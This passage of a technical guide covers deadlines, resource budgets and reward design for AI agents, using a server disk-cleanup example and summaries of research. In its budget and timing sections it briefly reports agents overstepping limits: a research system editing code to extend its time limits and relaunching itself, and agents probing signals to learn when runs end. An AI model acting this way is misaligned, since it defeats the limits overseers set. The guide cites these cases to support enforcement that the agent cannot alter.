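The import starts at 06:00 whatever the agent has done by then, so this deadline has to be in wall-clock time, the time that an ordinary clock shows. Software often limits agents by steps or turns instead, because these are easy to count. For a model that only writes text, length and time go together. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, point out that this stops being true once an agent uses tools. Over N rounds the total time is

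$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}\right)$$

where the first term is the time the model takes to write and the second is the time it waits for the tool. If the tool is much slower than the model, the number of rounds is roughly the time limit divided by the tool's running time. On the server, three hours therefore means about three attempts at archiving, however fast the model is.

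A time limit can also determine which agent does better. Ma and colleagues ran six sizes of the Qwen3 model on four text adventure games. In one game, with no delay after each action and a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter one because it could make more moves, an advantage that a limit on turns would have hidden. When each action took about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four games.

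*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tests the effect of a countdown more directly. Two copies of a model negotiated a job contract with several terms, such as salary and start date. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. The agents had no clock of their own. In one condition they learned the limit only at the start, and in the other every message also showed the seconds remaining.

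| Model | Deals closed when told the limit once | Deals closed with a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1-chat | 4% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 31% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 4% |

When GPT-5.1-chat had a limit of five to nine turns instead, it closed 98–100% of deals, so it could evidently negotiate. Its offers under time pressure were worth about the same with and without the countdown, but the odds that the other side accepted an offer were more than six times higher with the countdown.

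Sehgal and colleagues caution that a turn limit removes the need to estimate time but also lets agents write long messages without using up their allowance, so the two tasks are not equally hard. Only five of their ten comparisons between the two time conditions were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed so few deals in either condition that its problem may have been negotiation rather than tracking time. They also didn't test people, so nobody knows how people would do under the same rules.

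Their other tests make it hard to recommend a single remedy. Telling GPT-5.1-chat at every turn to "act with urgency" led it to close more deals than the countdown did, even though the message gave no information about the time. In follow-up tests in May 2026, telling the agents to work out the remaining time raised GPT-5.1-chat's deal rate from 2% to 36%, compared with 24% with a countdown. The same instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's rate from 16% to 14%, while a countdown raised it to 35%. Repeating the original limit at each turn helped two of the three models slightly and did not help the third.

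For the disk task, a countdown seems better than an urgent message. When a negotiation is about to end, accepting a decent offer is usually right, but on the server the most effective quick response is to delete the directory, and an urgent message might push the agent towards it. Each archiving attempt takes an hour, so the administrator can also give the countdown in attempts: "It is 03:00, and there is time for three more."

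### Agents that cannot see the clock

Hiding the clock to prevent the last-hour gamble can make the agent gamble sooner. Suppose a trained agent has a three-hour deadline, observes only the usage figure and the backup, and must make the same choice whenever it observes the same thing. A failed attempt at archiving changes neither, so the agent can't tell the first hour from the last. If it always archives, it succeeds 87.5% of the time, and if it always deletes, it succeeds 90% of the time. The agent therefore deletes at once and loses the backup in 10% of runs, compared with 2.5% for an agent that can see the clock.

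*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that, on simulated tasks with a time limit, a standard training method performed significantly better when the agent could observe the time. The paper also distinguishes a deadline, which is part of the task, from a cut-off that researchers use only to divide training into manageable sessions. An agent should plan for a deadline but ignore a cut-off. When the training method treated a cut-off as an interruption rather than an ending, a simulated one-legged robot trained in sessions of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

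### Whether agents keep to time

Language-model agents can usually check the time by running a command, but they don't always use that information well. Ma and colleagues gave models a timer and three quarters of the time they had taken on the same questions without a limit. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science. Five general-purpose models finished on time in 18–75% of cases, depending on the model and the set. GPT-5.1 finished a third of each mathematics set and just under half of the science questions on time, and it often didn't check the timer at all.

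Training can help models meet deadlines. Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward of zero for any late answer and a bonus for correct answers that grew with the share of the available time it used. On the harder mathematics set, it finished on time in 53% of cases, compared with 30% for the model it was based on, and its accuracy rose from 27% to 33%. The bonus makes sense for problems where more thought improves the answer, but on a server it would reward the agent for taking longer over a job it could finish quickly.

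These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on much longer work, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. Each task had an added instruction that asked the agent to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours, and was run with three different durations. The requested durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Nothing forced the agent to stop at the requested time, and a timer outside its working environment recorded how long it took. Runs within 5% of the requested duration counted as on time.

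| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical error | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, so it ran over time on 79% of the shortest requests and finished early on 89% of the longest. The OpenAI models ran in OpenAI's agent software and Fable ran in Anthropic's, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the software for Fable and Astra on 34 tasks. Most of the difference between the two models remained. They ran each task only once at each duration and tried only one wording, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain.

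The instruction in *AgentTime* was to keep working for the whole period, so these figures are not rates of missed deadlines. A deadline sets only a latest time, and an agent that does the whole job early has met it. An agent can also keep running for the whole period without using all of it productively. Among 49 of Astra's on-time runs on practical tasks, the agent was still improving the result or running a necessary job near the end in only 11. In 24 it was checking earlier work, and in the other 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to wait until the time was up. More time often made no difference to the score, which was the same for each agent's longest and shortest requests in more than 60% of tasks.

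The administrator should therefore write "by 06:00" rather than "work on this until 06:00". The second wording could keep an agent working on the server for hours after disk usage had fallen to 65%. Asking an agent to work for a full period makes sense only when extra work is likely to improve the result, as in a search for a faster program.

Agents also can't reliably predict how long a job will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to forecast the running time of each task, then compared the forecast with a separate run that had no time limit. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. Sol's median forecast was 15 minutes, but its median running time was six minutes. An agent that overestimates at 04:30 might not start a job that would have finished in time. The administrator should therefore give it the measured time for archiving,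 which is one hour.

The agents were much better at estimating how long a finished run had taken, provided the record of the run included times. Sol's estimates were typically off by 7% with these times and by a factor of more than five without them. Adding timestamps to the output of each command is therefore easy and useful. They may be a drawback where a time limit is also a safety measure. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that had probed an outside signal to learn when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to have come from OpenAI's internal runs.

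### Work in progress and the end of the run

Suppose the agent starts an archiving job at 05:20 and it is still running at 06:00. The agent has missed the deadline, even though it gave the command in time, because the import needs the space and an unfinished job is no use to it. Russell and Subramanian adopt the same rule for their agents. When time runs out, the agent acts on the best procedure it has completed and ignores any it has only begun. For other tasks, the administrator might count work in progress. If she had to submit a request to a supplier by 06:00, for example, sending it would be enough.

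A deadline for finishing a job also sets a deadline for starting it. If jobs take an hour, the agent's last chance to start one is at 05:00. *Control Barrier Functions for Prescribed-Time Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks Using Spatiotemporal Tubes* (Das, Bakshi and Jagtap, 2025) extends this idea to every moment of a run. In one example, a robot has eight seconds to cross a small area without touching any obstacle. The method calculates a moving region that starts around the robot, bends around the obstacles and arrives inside the target at exactly eight seconds. If the robot stays inside this region, it will arrive on time. The administrator could set similar checkpoints for a long copying job, such as half of the files by 03:00, to learn early if the job is running late.

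The agent has to stop at 06:00, even if it is in the middle of a copying job. It needs a few minutes to remove partial copies and write its report, and it should do nothing else during those minutes. The time should come from a clock outside `db-2`, because an agent with full access to the server could change the server's clock. The script that withdraws the agent's access should also run outside `db-2`.

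The administrator can now add the deadline to her specification:

> The agent starts at 23:00 UTC on Monday. Disk usage must be below 70% in a reading taken at 06:00 UTC on Tuesday, timed by a clock outside `db-2`. A job still running at that time does not count. The agent sees the current time before each action. An archiving job takes about one hour, so the agent starts none after 05:00. If the agent finishes early, it reports this and its access ends. Otherwise it stops at 06:00 and has ten minutes to remove partial copies and report the disk usage, what it tried and what remains. Its access then ends, whether or not it has reported. The failure list applies until the agent's access ends. If usage is still 70% or more at 06:00 and nothing on the failure list has happened, the outcome is "out of time".

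Real jobs don't take exactly an hour, so she may want to move the last start to 04:45. That would leave time for six attempts instead of seven and reduce the chance of success by archiving alone from 99.2% to 98.4%.

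## Setting resource budgets

The deadline gives the agent on `db-2` seven hours but doesn't limit the resources it may use in that time. *Agent Contracts* opens with a team whose four research agents had no budget and no stop conditions. For eleven days, two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill.

### Which resources to cap

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the resources an agent uses to think from those its actions use up in the world. On the disk task, the first are mostly tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which its provider charges for. The second include space in the archive and the archive's fees.

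A cap on one resource limits another only if the two rise together at a known rate, and tokens and money often don't. In one set of experiments with *AlphaLab* (2026), a multi-agent research system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed 195.3 million input tokens for about 120 dollars, while GPT-5.2 processed 84.3 million for about 150 dollars. These dollar figures exclude the graphics processors that ran the experiments, so a cap on the model bill would not have covered the full cost.

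The number of attempts is also a poor measure of token use. *FC-SWE* (2026), which trains agents to fix software, gave two models up to five attempts at each of 500 tasks, and the models stopped when they succeeded. The base model used about 8.2 million tokens per task, and a version with further training used about 6.3 million.

A time limit doesn't control storage. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that did machine-learning research and wrote papers about it. The researchers had set time limits on its experiments, but in one run the system saved a copy of its work after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In another, it kept relaunching itself until somebody stepped in.

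In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cap the number of calls that web-search agents can make to each tool. The number of searches determines how much an agent can find out, and a sensible token limit is hard to choose in advance. To compare runs, they add the price of the tokens to the price of the calls. The administrator can also cap a total like this, and set separate caps for anything that money doesn't measure well. For the disk task, she caps spending, archiving attempts and archive space.

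### Hard caps, prices and averages

A hard cap requires every run to stay within the budget. A cap on the average requires only that mean resource use over many runs stay within the budget, so a single run may exceed it. A penalty per unit of resource used is subtracted from the value of the result, and the agent decides how much to use, with no fixed limit.

Suppose each archiving attempt costs 10 dollars. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds needs two attempts on average, so it just meets a 20-dollar cap on average cost. But one run in 128 costs more than 70 dollars, and there is no limit on how much a single run can cost.

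Putting a price on resources doesn't stop the agent either. If freeing the disk is worth 30 dollars, and the next attempt has an expected value of 15 dollars and costs 10, the agent makes the attempt. If it fails, the agent faces the same choice again, so it could spend 100 dollars on a job worth 30. A price works better when each extra unit of the resource adds less value than the one before. For the report on why the disk filled up, for example, the agent can stop once further analysis adds less value than it costs.

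Average caps are common in planning research because they are easy to calculate with. *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Wu and Durfee, 2014) describes a method that calculates the expected number of times an agent takes each action, so a limit on those numbers is a limit on the average. The paper also deals with limits that apply at every moment, such as the weight a Mars rover can carry, where unused capacity from one day can't be added to the next.

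A cap on average cost suits a company that cleans thousands of servers and pays one monthly bill. A single costly run needs a hard cap because there are no cheaper runs to offset it. The company can use both kinds of cap.

A hard cap brings back the last-hour gamble, now on the last attempt in the budget. But if the agent has seven attempts, deleting the largest directory on the last one raises its chance of success only from 99.2% to 99.8%, and loses the backup in one run out of 640. The administrator can take the directory off the permitted list with little effect on the chance of success.

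### How large the cap should be

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of attempts n needed for a chance q of success is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For archiving, p is 0.5. A 99% chance of success requires at least 6.6 attempts, so the cap should be seven.

| Cap on attempts | Chance of success | Average attempts used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
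| 4 | 93.8% | 1.88 |
| 7 | 99.2% | 1.98 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2.00 |

Suppose each attempt at a job costs 10 dollars and independently has a 50% chance of success. The average job then takes two attempts, but an agent limited to two attempts fails one time in four. Raising the limit to seven increases the average cost only from 15 to about 20 dollars, because the agent stops when it succeeds.

The formula is too optimistic if attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose the archive is unreachable on one night in ten, and no attempt can succeed on those nights. The chance that this is one of those nights rises from 10% to 47% after three failures, and to 93% after seven. Someone should look at the errors after the third failure, before the agent spends another 40 dollars.

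Token use is harder to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that a few programming runs use far more tokens than the rest, and that agents' forecasts of their own use correlate only weakly to moderately with actual use. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap trial can help predict the cost of a new task, and that more careful task descriptions make some tasks substantially cheaper. The administrator should therefore run the agent several times on a test server and set the token allowance well above the typical run.

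The cap must also be large enough for at least one complete attempt. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) first planned to set token caps for a program-repair test from percentiles of earlier runs. Their middle cap was too small for even a first call to the model on seven of the 11 trial tasks. They switched to multiples of the number of tokens needed for one attempt. On one set of tasks, agents with enough tokens for one, two and four attempts solved 63%, 71% and 82%, respectively.

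### What Agent Contracts adds

*Agent Contracts* makes the budget one of seven parts of a contract. The others are the input, the required output, the skills the agent may use, the time allowed, the success criteria and the conditions that end the contract. Each resource has its own limit, and reaching any limit ends the contract. An agent therefore can't make up for too many web searches by using fewer tokens.

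The administrator would need to change two of the rules. The first gives each success criterion a weight, and an agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it meets reach a threshold. If keeping the backup had a weight of 0.2 and the threshold were 0.8, an agent could lose the backup and still fulfil the contract, so her failure states have to stay outside this sum. The second rule counts reaching a limit as a violation, so an agent that succeeds on its seventh and last attempt meets the conditions for both "fulfilled" and "violated". She should state that using the whole budget is allowed.

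The paper reports four experiments, all with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. In the main one, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 problems. With a contract, the agents were limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and received regular updates on what they had used. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract reduced average token use from 34,606 to 3,461 and made the variance 525 times smaller. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with a contract and 60.0% without. The difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out that the contract lowered the success rate.

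The token cap can't explain the saving. If even one of the 70 runs had reached 50,000 tokens, the variance under the contract would have been far larger than the paper reports. The limit of three rounds, the updates or both must have produced the saving, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

In the second experiment, three agents researched 50 topics on a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. The agents' individual budgets never added up to more than the total, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software learns how many tokens a call used only when the call ends, so it can refuse the next call but can't interrupt a call that is using too many. A limit on the length of each reply keeps the overrun smaller.

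The other two experiments were also small. On 50 logic puzzles, agents given more time and reasoning solved 86%, compared with 70% in the most hurried setting. On 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts reduced token use by 23% with no significant difference in quality. These results support limiting rounds and tracking agents' resource use, but they come from the framework's own developers and from models that are now old.

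### Dividing a budget among agents

When an agent delegates work, *Agent Contracts* requires that the agents' total use of each resource stays within the original budget. With cⱼ for the amount agent j uses, the rule is

$$\sum_j c_j \le B$$

A lead agent can divide its budget but can't enlarge it by creating helpers. The paper suggests reserving 10–15% for coordination and surprises. The lead agent can divide the rest equally, by expected difficulty or in response to requests, and anything an agent doesn't spend returns to the common pool. If the administrator had 800 dollars for ten servers, reserved 10% and divided the rest equally, each server's agent would get 72 dollars, enough for seven attempts.

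The rule fails if two agents can spend the same money. Suppose a shared account holds 70 dollars and two agents each want to start a 40-dollar job. If both check the balance before either pays, both go ahead and they spend 80 dollars. When Khan (2026) tested this situation in *Token Budgets*, ordinary code that ran several agents at once overspent in all 30 trials. Three versions written more carefully never overspent, including one that used a simple counter that only one agent could update at a time. Agents that share an account should therefore reserve money before they spend it.

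Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of budget overruns from 21 open-source projects. A wider catalogue of 110 entries also includes missing budget features. Retry loops are its largest group, with 27 entries, while 11 entries involve delegation. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Two reviewers agreed only moderately on which cause applied to each entry.

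### Telling the agent and stopping it

A budget in the agent's instructions depends on the agent's cooperation, while software outside the agent can block further calls once the budget is spent. Nabi and colleagues tested the two separately. A small open model tried to repair 136 faulty programs four times each, with a cap of about two attempts each time. Some agents were told the cap, some got no message about it, and some got an unrelated sentence of similar length.

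| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no message | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, no message | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the cost per solved task to about one-twelfth. The apparent benefit of stating the budget was no larger than that of adding an unrelated sentence. A countdown made no difference.

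Liu and colleagues got a better result with search agents. When they raised the limit on each tool from 30 calls to 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2, because it stopped before it needed the extra calls. Showing the model its remaining budget after each call raised its accuracy on a set of hard search questions from 12.6% to 14.6%. With a limit of ten calls per tool, the same change raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%.

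The two studies' results may differ because a search agent can choose to try another source or stop, whereas the agents in the repair test submitted a complete program every turn. But Liu and colleagues also gave their agents advice on how to search at each budget level and didn't compare the budget figures with unrelated text, so the figures alone may not explain the gain. For the disk task, showing the agent its remaining attempts uses almost no resources and helps it plan, but the administrator shouldn't rely on this to keep the agent within budget.

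*The AI Scientist* shows why the limit has to be one the agent can't change. In 2024, when some experiments ran past their time limits, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making the experiments faster. The researchers acknowledged that they had done little to isolate the system from its surroundings. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions, some by breaking constraints their developers had intended. Neither the 2024 case nor a collection of striking cases can show how often current agents would do this.

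An agent can safely have some control over its limits if a higher limit stays fixed. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that run psychology-style studies with human participants. The coding agent chooses how long its programs may run, up to a fixed maximum, and has a separate hard limit on storage. On `db-2`, a program on another machine should count the money spent and the attempts made, and the agent should have no password that lets it change either cap.

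### Whether agents see the end coming

An agent that knew it was going to run out of budget could stop early and save the rest. To test whether models can predict this, Lin and colleagues recorded five models working without a budget on box-moving puzzles, search questions, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run one turn at a time, asking the same model at every turn to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible.

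When the ranges were wrong, they were more often too low than too high, for every model on every kind of task. In runs that failed, the models still called success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of the warnings came in the last 20% of the budget. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at judging whether they would succeed.

Even late warnings have some value. Stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models gave these estimates when prompted in a replay, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would give a warning unprompted while working on a task.

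Whether agents overestimate or underestimate may also depend on the resource, since the agents in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests mostly overestimated their running time. The administrator can avoid relying on either kind of forecast by having the outside program alert the engineer on call after three failed attempts. If the archive is working normally, the engineer will be alerted on one night in eight.

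### When the budget runs out

An agent that spends its last dollar on an archiving attempt can't afford to remove a partial copy or report what happened. It therefore needs a reserve, and should start a step only if

$$\text{spent so far} + \text{highest likely cost of the step} + \text{reserve} \;\le\; \text{cap}$$

With a cap of 80 dollars and a reserve of 10, the agent can start seven attempts at 10 dollars each but not an eighth. The program that tracks spending should enforce this rule, because the agent might use the reserve for one more attempt. Nabi and colleagues used a similar rule for model calls, reserving 512 tokens for each reply. If a reply still went over the cap, their software ended the run without testing the repair in it, even if the repair was correct.

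The reserve may be too small, so the job should be safe to interrupt. Checking a copy before deleting the original helps here too, because a sudden stop then leaves at worst an extra copy.

Running out of budget is a separate outcome from success, even if the agent submits some work. SWE-agent, a coding agent that Nabi and colleagues describe, automatically submits whatever changes it has made when it exceeds its budget. This can save useful work, but the submission doesn't mean the agent thought it had finished, so the checker still has to test the result as usual. On `db-2`, the run is a success if usage is 69% when the money runs out and nothing on the failure list has happened, but at 75% it is out of budget, however much the agent has archived.

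The administrator can now add the budget:

> The agent may start at most seven archiving attempts, spend at most 80 dollars on model use and archive charges, and use at most 300 GB of archive space. A program outside `db-2` enforces these limits and shows the agent what remains. The program reserves 10 dollars for removing partial copies and writing the report, and refuses any step that could use this reserve. After three failed attempts, the program alerts the engineer on call. Using the whole budget is not a failure. If the remaining budget doesn't allow another attempt, the agent removes partial copies and reports the disk usage, what it spent, what it tried and what remains. Its access then ends. If disk usage is still 70% or more and nothing on the failure list has happened, the outcome is "out of budget".

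## Turning the specification into a reward for a trained agent

Suppose the company has many servers like `db-2` and decides to train its own agent on test copies of them, using reinforcement learning. The training software adjusts the agent's policy to maximize the expected total reward. The specification defines only outcomes: success, failure, out of time or budget, and blocked. Somebody has to assign a reward to each, and those rewards determine how much risk to the backup the agent will accept for a better chance of success.

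Three simple rewards can each lead the agent to risk destroying the backup. In all three cases, it can archive old logs, which works half the time and does no harm, or delete the largest directory, which works 90% of the time and destroys the backup the other 10%.

### A penalty for losing the backup

If the task has a deadline, the designer can give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for being late and −c for losing the backup. In the last hour, the expected reward is 0.5 for archiving and 0.9 − 0.1c for deleting. The agent therefore deletes if c is below 4, is indifferent at 4, and archives if c is higher. With more than an hour left, it archives first whatever c is.

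When c is 0, the expected reward is the probability of success, so this reward translates the reach-avoid formula exactly. It also leads the agent to take the last-hour gamble. Setting c above 4 deliberately departs from the formula. With a three-hour deadline, this lowers the chance of success from 97.5% to 87.5% but removes the 2.5% chance of losing the backup.

A very large penalty isn't safe either. Suppose each attempt at archiving has a one in 100,000 chance of damaging the backup. An attempt is then worth about 0.5 − c/100,000, so if the penalty c is above 50,000, the agent does better by doing nothing.

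### A cost for every hour

If there is no deadline, the designer can give the agent a penalty of 1 for every hour it works and f for losing the backup, and end the run when it reaches the goal or loses the backup. The expected penalty is 2 for archiving until it works and 1 + 0.1f for deleting at once, so the agent deletes at once whenever f is below 10. This reward is equivalent to the soft deadline, expressed in different units.

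Hourly costs also cause problems when the agent can reach a *dead end*, which is what planning researchers call a state from which the goal is unreachable. Losing the backup leads to a dead end, because no later action can satisfy the specification. If the run continued from there, the hourly cost would add up forever, so any plan with some chance of losing the backup would have an infinite expected cost. If every plan has some such chance, their expected costs are all infinite, and a planner that minimises expected cost can't choose between them.

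One solution is to end the run at a dead end and apply a fixed penalty, as f does here. This makes the plans comparable, but the designer still has to get a threshold right. Another is to find the plans with the highest chance of reaching the goal, then choose the one with the lowest cost. On the disk task, this selects archiving without any penalty, because archiving is certain to succeed eventually. But the rule is lexicographic, so an agent following it would also accept any delay to avoid the slightest risk.

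The penalty also has to work when the agent is blocked. Suppose the archive has closed for good. Each hour subtracts 1 from the reward and only deletion can end the run, so the agent deletes however large f is. The designer should let it stop and report instead, with a penalty b. If b is less than 2, the agent reports at once even when archiving would work. If b is more than 1 + 0.1f, it still deletes. With f at 100, any b between 2 and 11 avoids both problems, but with f at 10, no b does.

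### A discount on later rewards

Many training methods *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) below 1 for each step of delay. Suppose the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal, nothing for anything else, and γ applies once an hour. Let V be the value of archiving until it works. After one hour the agent has either succeeded or is back where it started, so

$$V = \gamma\,(0.5 + 0.5\,V), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}$$

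Deleting at once is worth 0.9γ, which is more than V if γ is below 8/9, or about 0.889.

The task has no deadline, but the discount acts like one. Multiplying the reward by 0.889 for each hour affects the agent's choice the same way as a one-in-nine chance, every hour, that time runs out. The agent behaves as if it had an unknown deadline, nine hours away on average.

This deadline is easy to set by accident. Even with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, an agent that takes one step a minute sees rewards lose 45% of their value every hour (0.99⁶⁰ is about 0.55), so it deletes at once. To avoid this, γ would have to be above 0.998.

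### What the thresholds depend on

The designer can calculate all three thresholds here only because the example gives the probabilities. Other probabilities give other thresholds:

| Chance that archiving works in an hour | Chance that deleting loses the backup | Threshold for c, with a deadline | Threshold for f, with an hourly cost | Threshold for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4 | 10 | 0.889 |
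| 10% | 10% | 8 | 90 | 0.988 |
| 1% | 10% | 8.9 | 990 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 1% | 49 | 100 | 0.990 |

The agent deletes if the penalty in the reward is below the threshold. As the last row shows, the less likely deletion is to destroy the backup, the larger the penalty has to be to prevent deletion. Small risks are also the hardest to measure. If the true risk were 10%, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no loss in 20 trial deletions, and telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk would take hundreds or thousands of trials.

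### Whether a better reward would avoid the problem

For tasks without a deadline, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no discounted reward avoids it. They ask for a translation that works without knowing the environment's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each state. It preserves optimality if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the chance of satisfying the specification:

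$$\Pi_{\text{reward}} \subseteq \Pi_{\text{specification}} \quad\text{for all transition probabilities}$$

Even for the simple goal "eventually reach b", there are environments where every discounted reward fails this test, including rewards that depend on the whole history of the run. The same argument works for the goal "never leave the safe states".

The proof uses an example much like the disk task, in which the agent chooses between two routes. At first, one leads straight to the goal and the other never reaches it, so the reward has to favour the first by some margin. The probabilities then change slightly, giving the first route a small chance of failing and the second a tiny chance of reaching the goal at each step, so the second is certain to get there eventually. The second route is now better, but the agent still takes the first, because the second looks the same as before for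 a very long time and discounting has made the reward negligible by the time it reaches the goal.

In any one environment, a discount factor close enough to 1 works with a suitable reward, even for complicated temporal-logic formulas. But how close it must be depends on the environment's transition probabilities, as in the last column of the table.

But Alur and colleagues also show that reaching a goal or staying safe can be translated into a reward without knowing the probabilities if the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. On the disk task, the agent would get a reward of 1 for every hour after reaching the goal. Archiving until it works would then average 1 in the long run, compared with 0.9 for deleting, so the agent would archive.

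*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) extends this to every formula in linear temporal logic, answering a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. The extension requires a reward with memory, meaning one that can depend on the agent's earlier steps. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that goes once earns the same long-run average reward as one that never goes, because a single visit doesn't change an average over unlimited time.

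Under a long-run average reward, an agent that waits a year before archiving scores as well as one that starts tonight, because a finite delay doesn't change the average. Learning is also guaranteed to succeed only in the limit, so no fixed amount of practice is sure to be enough.

These results all concern tasks without a deadline. If the task has a deadline and the agent can see the time, a reward of 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise captures the goal exactly, without a discount or probabilities. The designer still has to choose the penalty for losing the backup.

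### Tasks that need a memory

Most training methods assume a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the agent has to archive two folders of logs and there are two archives, A and B. The administrator doesn't mind which archive it uses, provided both folders go to the same one. If the state shows only which folder is next, the reward can give a₁ or b₁ for sending the first folder to A or B, and a₂ or b₂ for the second. But

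$$(a_1 + a_2) + (b_1 + b_2) = (a_1 + b_2) + (b_1 + a_2)$$

The two acceptable plans are on the left and the two unacceptable ones are on the right. The two sides have equal totals, so the acceptable plans can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. One example is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases.

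Abel and colleagues' algorithm takes a small, known environment and either finds a reward that works or shows that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them, which matters to a company that wants one agent for many servers. They don't give a general description of the tasks that have no suitable reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) looks for the exact conditions under which a suitable reward exists in three classes of task, including those with several objectives and those where the agent should be sensitive to risk.

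In the two-folder example, the solution is to add to the state a record of where the first folder went. A *reward machine* does this systematically. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton that takes in events from the environment, moves from state to state, and outputs the reward to use at each step. The agent sees both the machine's state and the environment's. A reward based on past events can then be determined from the current pair of states alone, so ordinary training methods can learn from it.

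In the main example, an agent in an office has to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. The reward machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the agent picks up the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, it gets a reward of 1 and the run ends. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the run ends with no reward.

For the disk, the designer can reuse the automaton for "check the copy, then delete the original, and never change the backup". She only has to assign rewards to its moves, such as 0.1 for the first check, 1 for reaching "Done" and −c for reaching "Failed". The automaton leaves "Waiting for A" only once, so the agent can't collect the 0.1 again by rechecking the same copy.

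Reward machines can also speed up learning. After each step, the training software can work out what reward the same action would have earned in every other state of the machine, and the agent learns from all of these cases. A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't count without limit, but it can count the seven archiving attempts in the administrator's budget.

The designer still has to choose the machine's reward values. In the coffee example, breaking a decoration earns the same reward as never delivering the coffee. Suppose a shortcut saves ten steps but has a 5% chance of breaking something. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ten extra steps of the longer route reduce the expected reward by about 10% (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), while the shortcut's risk of breakage reduces it by only 5%, so the agent takes the shortcut.

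Ordinary reward machines can't express deadlines in clock time. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to them, so that their transitions can depend on how much time has passed. In one example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger before a clock passes 14, and it earns more for driving slowly. Rewards and costs can also depend on where the agent waits. In another example, two runs take the same actions, but the one that waits in a good state scores 6.4 and the one that waits in a bad state scores 5.1.

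Adding a clock enlarges the learning problem by a limited amount, because all times after the last deadline are treated as one value. For a seven-hour deadline measured in whole hours, the clock has nine values: 0 to 7, and "later". Combined with the four states of the log automaton, that makes 36 combinations. Roy and colleagues tested their method on small benchmark problems, storing a separate value for every combination of state and action, which would be impossible for a real server.

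### Rewards for getting closer

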